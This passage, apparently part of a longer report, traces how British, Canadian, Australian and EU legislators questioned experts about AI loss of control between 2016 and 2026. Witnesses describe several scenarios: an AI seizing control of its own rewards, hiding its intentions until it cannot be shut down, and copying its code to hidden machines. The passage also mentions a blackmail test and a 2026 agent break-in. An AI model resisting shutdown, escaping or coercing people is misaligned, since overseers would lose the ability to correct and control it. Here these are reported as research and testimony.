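Under the coding rule used above for the June 2025 House hearing, about 12 of the session's 82 numbered questions were control questions, asked by Dowd, Stringer, Blackwood and Green. This share is not comparable with the American tally because the Commons numbers even short follow-ups as separate questions.

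### From the evidence to the government's reply

The Science and Technology Committee's report came out on October 12, 2016. Its section on "safety and control" is mostly about verification, and it quotes Muggleton's reply to Dowd. It also mentions work by Google DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch", and cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that Brockman and Horvitz cited to senators seven weeks later. The report quotes Cotton-Barratt on the game of Go, health data and Britain's lead in this research. But its chapter on ethics and law leaves out his estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, including the 10 percent chance, and says instead that some of AI's larger effects "might still be decades away".

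One recommendation in the report does bear on loss of control. The idea came from the written evidence, in which the groups concerned with humanity's future suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s. At the hearing, Jennings praised the Warnock model, and Cotton-Barratt told members to write rules that would still work if systems became much more powerful. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector, but it recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would advise the government on, among other things, "any regulation required on limits to its progression", where "its" refers to AI.

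Nine days later the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the idea, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The government published its reply on January 16, 2017, about five weeks after the conventional two-month deadline. The next day the Royal Society (2017) published a response from the leaders of its data governance project. They welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on experts to find the best principles and the soundest regulation, and gave phones, smart meters and toys as examples of the technology.

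The government never set up a commission at the Turing Institute. In June 2018 it pointed to three other new bodies: the AI Council, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and a center for data ethics. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes their joint task as making Britain "a global leader on AI". The report's idea of a body that would advise on limits seems to have disappeared by the time these institutions were set up.

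That 2018 reply was to a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. The committee proposed five principles for an AI code, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This principle limits what power people may give a machine, but does not cover a machine that acquires such power by itself.

The government replied to the Lords committee's report in about ten weeks, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Lords debated the report and the reply together in November, and the minister acknowledged that the committee's chairman had given the government "a mixed scorecard" (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018, in Hansard, the official record of debates). Inquiries in the Lords therefore have an extra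 stage in which members can tell a minister in person what they think of the reply.

### A question about everyday risks

The Commons committee started an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022 and held its first public session on January 25, 2023. Greg Clark, the chairman, said he had asked ChatGPT to write three questions for such an inquiry. They covered ethics and transparency, jobs and the economy, and the balance between innovation and protection, but not control. Clark found them uncannily similar to the committee's own questions.

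The first witnesses were Maike Osborne (listed as Michael in the transcript), a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. They brought up misalignment and loss of control while answering questions about other things.

Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked about bias. Osborne said that bad data is not the only source of bias, because AI pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". As an example, Osborne told of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog was soon rescuing children every other day, and people found that it was pushing them into the river. Stuart Russell made the same point to American senators six months later with the story of King Midas.

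Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, then asked Cohen about AI more capable than people. He said he expected it to come but had no idea when. She next asked about the risks AI systems pose "to their own users or to those who encounter them in everyday life", and how to reduce them. Cohen replied that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

His explanation, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), compares training AI to training a dog with treats. The dog does what its owner wants as long as it can only get treats from the owner, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. A bear in the woods would probably take a bag of treats by force. In the same way, he said, an AI system that could seize control of its own rewards would do so, and would then direct as much energy as it could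 toward keeping that control, leaving none for people.

Crouch said she had mainly asked how to reduce the risk, and that Cohen had implied nobody could. Cohen said it was possible. He argued that the danger comes only from systems that plan far ahead using a model of the world they have learned. Systems that make predictions or imitate people would be much safer. He said regulators could therefore forbid certain algorithms and preserve most of AI's economic value. The rules would apply to a model's design, so regulators would not have to look inside it, which he thought was unlikely to work. His proposal was more precise than those American members usually hear, but nobody asked whether any company was already building the systems it would forbid.

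Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, compared Cohen's scenario to the plot of "Terminator" and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen said that people could certainly do so today, but that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising any alarm while people could still shut it down, and might copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe thought this unrealistic and said, "Let's not go down that rabbit hole too much". He then asked whether testing a system repeatedly would show that it was reliable. Cohen said that tests would not help much with a true catastrophe.

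Aaron Bell, another Conservative, returned to the subject. He referred to the "slightly bleaker part" of the witnesses' written evidence, so he had come prepared. He asked whether the fear about AI was like the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen said that academics had looked more closely at both fears, and only the one about CERN had gone away.

Bell then asked whether regulation was realistic, since it would have to be global and some countries might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars that is labeled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone, and said that no country would race to press it if all of them understood what it did. Osborne also thought the bleak scenario was realistic, and compared people's prospects to those of the dodo. Osborne hoped that countries might regulate AI as they had regulated nuclear weapons, but said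 that an arms race was already under way between the United States and China and among companies.

Bell asked ten numbered questions, far more than an American member can fit into five minutes, and the chair interrupted him only once. He ended by asking where AI would be in five, ten and twenty years. Cohen said there was a small chance of something like his scenario within five years, and a chance that it would not happen for another sixty.

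Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, asked whether a rule could make an AI system know that it is "beholden to a higher master". Cohen was less confident that anyone could write such a rule. Fletcher was more positive with the second panel, telling a witness from techUK, a trade group, that Britain needed to embrace AI's opportunities despite "some of the apocalyptic things".

### What the reports of 2023 and 2024 made of it

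The committee's interim report, published at the end of August 2023, listed twelve challenges for AI governance, beginning with bias and ending with "the existential challenge". On the last, the committee wrote only that some people consider AI a major threat to human life and that, if they might be right, governance should protect national security. The committee treated Cohen's warning as a possibility and a matter for national security, although he had proposed forbidding certain algorithms. The report did give the subject its own heading, which the congressional white paper that followed the House hearings of 2018 had not.

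The final report came out on May 28, 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for an election, so a new government had to answer it. None of the four members who had asked about loss of control in January 2023 (Crouch, Metcalfe, Bell and Fletcher) returned to the Commons after the election.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, by observing that some people consider AI overhyped while others fear machines that will outstrip "our comprehension and, ultimately, control". The committee, which looked only three years ahead, concluded that fears of an existential threat were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* lists these as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content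 and disinformation.

The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. These positions are compatible, because a danger can be unlikely within three years and still worth testing for. But the committee's judgment that a catastrophe was unlikely depended largely on the choice of three years, since Cohen's scenario had only a small chance within five. The three-year period ends in early 2027. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a much smaller version of the behavior Cohen had described.

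The Lords committee also worried about who was advising the government. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, it asked for safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". It proposed stronger governance within the government's technology department and the regulators. Rachel Leach raised a similar concern about the witnesses before American senators.

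The House of Lords debated the report in November 2024, more than nine months after it came out. One peer was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development without regulation (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). The peer accepted the committee's account of AI's benefits but asked what people would have to give up for them.

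### Superintelligence and human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the most direct British questions about superintelligence. The committee, which has six members from each house, took written evidence until September 2025 on how to regulate AI. Its chairman, the peer David Alton, was already worried. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Alton (2025) wrote that he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on AI's existential threats.

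On December 17, 2025, the committee questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania. Doreen Lawrence, a Labour peer, asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves. Both witnesses said no. In an answer Lawrence called "scary stuff", Yampolskiy added that it would not matter if the companies were trustworthy, because none had published a method for controlling superintelligence.

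Simon Murray, a Conservative peer, asked the witnesses for ten-year forecasts and how certain they were of them. Yampolskiy cited prediction markets that put human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and thought a 90 percent chance was reasonable. He expected superintelligence soon afterwards and said the best course was never to build it. Murray asked, "How do you stop it being developed?"

That question was better than most because it asked for a method. Yampolskiy said there was no single tool. Governments could ban development where they had the power to, and appeal to executives' interest in staying alive. They could also look at training data, since a general system needs almost all available data, while a system for biology might need only DNA. He admitted that these steps would at best delay the problem. Mollick preferred to plan for several scenarios. He recalled that in 2022 the best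 forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that two companies' systems won gold in 2025.

Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the Commons, then called the right to life the most fundamental human right. Someone had sent him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing against superintelligence, and he had read the introduction. He asked the witnesses how concerned they were on a scale of one to ten. "Eleven", said Yampolskiy. Swayne asked whether he should build a bunker, and Yampolskiy said bunkers would not help. Mollick answered four or five, but told the committee not to let that "discourage you from listening to the 11s".

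Swayne got this idea from an unsolicited book. We can rarely see where a legislator came across an idea. His scale, though it sounds crude, made both witnesses commit to an answer, and even the one more skeptical about superintelligence was moderately worried.

In the last question, Navnit Dholakia, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which two things the committee should recommend to the government. Yampolskiy recommended calling uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and banning its development in Britain. Mollick wanted a fast-moving body that keeps up with the newest models, and public investment in a few areas such as tutoring.

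The committee now had a specific proposal to put to the government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and three regulators among the other witnesses. On February 25, 2026, the committee questioned Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and nobody asked him about superintelligence or a ban. Swayne asked about a European treaty on AI and about backup systems for public services. Murray asked about compensation and procurement.

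Narayan brought up long-term risk himself, to play it down. Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and he had just returned from its successor in India. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he called the talks at Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people. He preferred the Indian summit, where 250,000 people had taken part and the discussion was about harms people experience now. No member objected, although attendance at a summit is not evidence of whether a danger is real.

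A vote in the Lords cut the session short, and the last two questions went to Narayan for a written reply. One came from Alton and the other from a guest, Chi Onwurah, and either could have been about control.

Members of the Lords raised superintelligence on the floor of the House four times between January 8 and February 3, 2026. In the first debate, Nicholas Fairfax, a Conservative, feared there might be "a window of only, say, five years" in which to protect humanity, according to Hansard (2026). In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, took a definition of superintelligence from a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into levels by comparing it with human abilities.

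Kulveer Ranger, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords on February 3 that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Cotton-Barratt had given the Commons a similar estimate ten years earlier, but he had also put a 10 percent chance on general AI arriving in the 2020s. Seven weeks before Ranger spoke, Yampolskiy had given a parliamentary committee a date more than a decade earlier than Ranger's.

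Anthropic's blackmail test also came up in the House of Lords. The Bishop of Hereford said that early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers, according to extracts Lovkush published in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*. In the test, an ordinary chatbot of its day had threatened a fictional executive. Another speaker wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to open their models to its AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary agreements. Narayan saw no reason to change the institute's legal status when Onwurah asked him about it that February.

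In these debates peers address a minister rather than experts, so they can test what the government will do but not whether a danger is real. Several asked about a law on which the government had promised to consult. A witness told the human rights committee that it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to UK Parliament, and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. But rules on loss of control would belong in a law on future models, so the narrow bill might suit Fairfax better than it suited the witness.

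### Canada, Australia and the European Parliament

In Canada, questions about loss of control came up during the study of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The bill combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Yoshua Bengio testified to the House of Commons industry committee in December 2023, five months after he appeared before the US Senate, and urged members to pass a law quickly, even an imperfect one. The committee was still working through the bill when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and the bill died. A Canadian committee that publishes a report can ask the government for a full response within 120 days, but that rule does not help a witness whose advice concerns an unfinished bill.

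Australia's Senate set up a select committee on adopting AI in March 2024. The committee reported that November, and its first recommendation was an economy-wide law covering high-risk uses of AI. It also wanted general-purpose models listed as high-risk. A law built around uses works well for hiring software or medical devices but less well for misalignment, where the danger comes from a system doing something nobody is using it to do. Listing the models themselves partly solves this. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of a new act.

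The European Parliament's special committee on AI worked from 2020 to 2022 and finished before ChatGPT came out. It had no power to write laws, and its report covered everything from health to defense. But its chairman, Dragoș Tudorache, then helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to its preamble, these include problems of control and of alignment with human intent, which international discussions had identified. The special committee probably contributed more to the act by giving Tudorache experience than by raising these risks.

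### Longer inquiries and the same few witnesses

The table shows the four British sessions described above, coded by the same rule as the June 2025 House hearing. The last column leaves out chairs' opening remarks.

| Session | Who first raised loss of control or misalignment | Members who asked a control question |
|---|---|---|
| May 24, 2016 | Blackwood, quoting Musk | Dowd, Stringer, Blackwood, Green (of 8 present) |
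| Jan. 25, 2023, first panel | Osborne, answering a question about bias | Crouch, Metcalfe, Bell, Fletcher (of 9) |
| Dec. 17, 2025 | Alton, quoting Hawking | Murray, Swayne (of 6) |
| Feb. 25, 2026, minister | Nobody; Narayan mentioned "long-term risk" | None (of 8, plus a guest) |

Members of these committees followed up more during a hearing than members of Congress did, because they had time to. Dowd, Stringer and Bell all got a clearer answer by asking again. The advantage shrinks over the months of an inquiry. Murray and Swayne had heard Yampolskiy ask for a ban but did not mention it when they had a government minister in front of them ten weeks later, an opportunity the House committee that questioned Mark Beall did not have.

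The best example of long follow-up concerns regulation in general. In 2023 the Commons committee asked the government to analyze the gaps in its regulation of AI. In February 2026 Onwurah, who chairs that committee's successor, joined a session of the human rights committee and asked Narayan whether anyone had done so. Narayan said that he had not seen a single study of gaps across the economy, and described one gap in online safety law that the government had found and was closing. "You found one gap and identified it", said Onwurah. The question outlasted an election and a change of government because a committee had put it in writing and a member was willing to pursue it. No committee had put Cohen's proposal to forbid certain algorithms in writing, and no member pursued it.

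A small group of people brought the idea of loss of control from one inquiry to another. Osborne had also testified to the Science and Technology Committee in June 2016 (transcript, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2016), and that year's report quoted her warning that nobody could yet fully verify algorithms. Cotton-Barratt told members in 2016 that he knew of only three academic centers working on the long-term effects of AI, his own in Oxford and two at Cambridge. Simon Beard and Stephen Cave, researchers from the two Cambridge centers, later testified together to the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning.

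Bengio has had the widest reach. He testified in Washington and Ottawa within five months in 2023, and he leads the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition Narayan helped launch in India. In January 2026 the human rights committee heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to design safer AI. Legislators in three countries have therefore relied partly on one scientist's circle to understand the danger. Yampolskiy, Cohen and Russell reached similar conclusions by other routes, which makes this reliance less worrying, but a committee that hears two people from Bengio's circle may not have heard two independent opinions.

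Legislators in different parliaments repeat the same famous quotations even more readily than they call the same witnesses. In 2016, Blackwood and Cruz both cited Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon. Alton opened the December 2025 session with a warning from Hawking, who died in 2018, that AI would "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate". This was apparently the same passage that Cruz had read to witnesses in December 2017.
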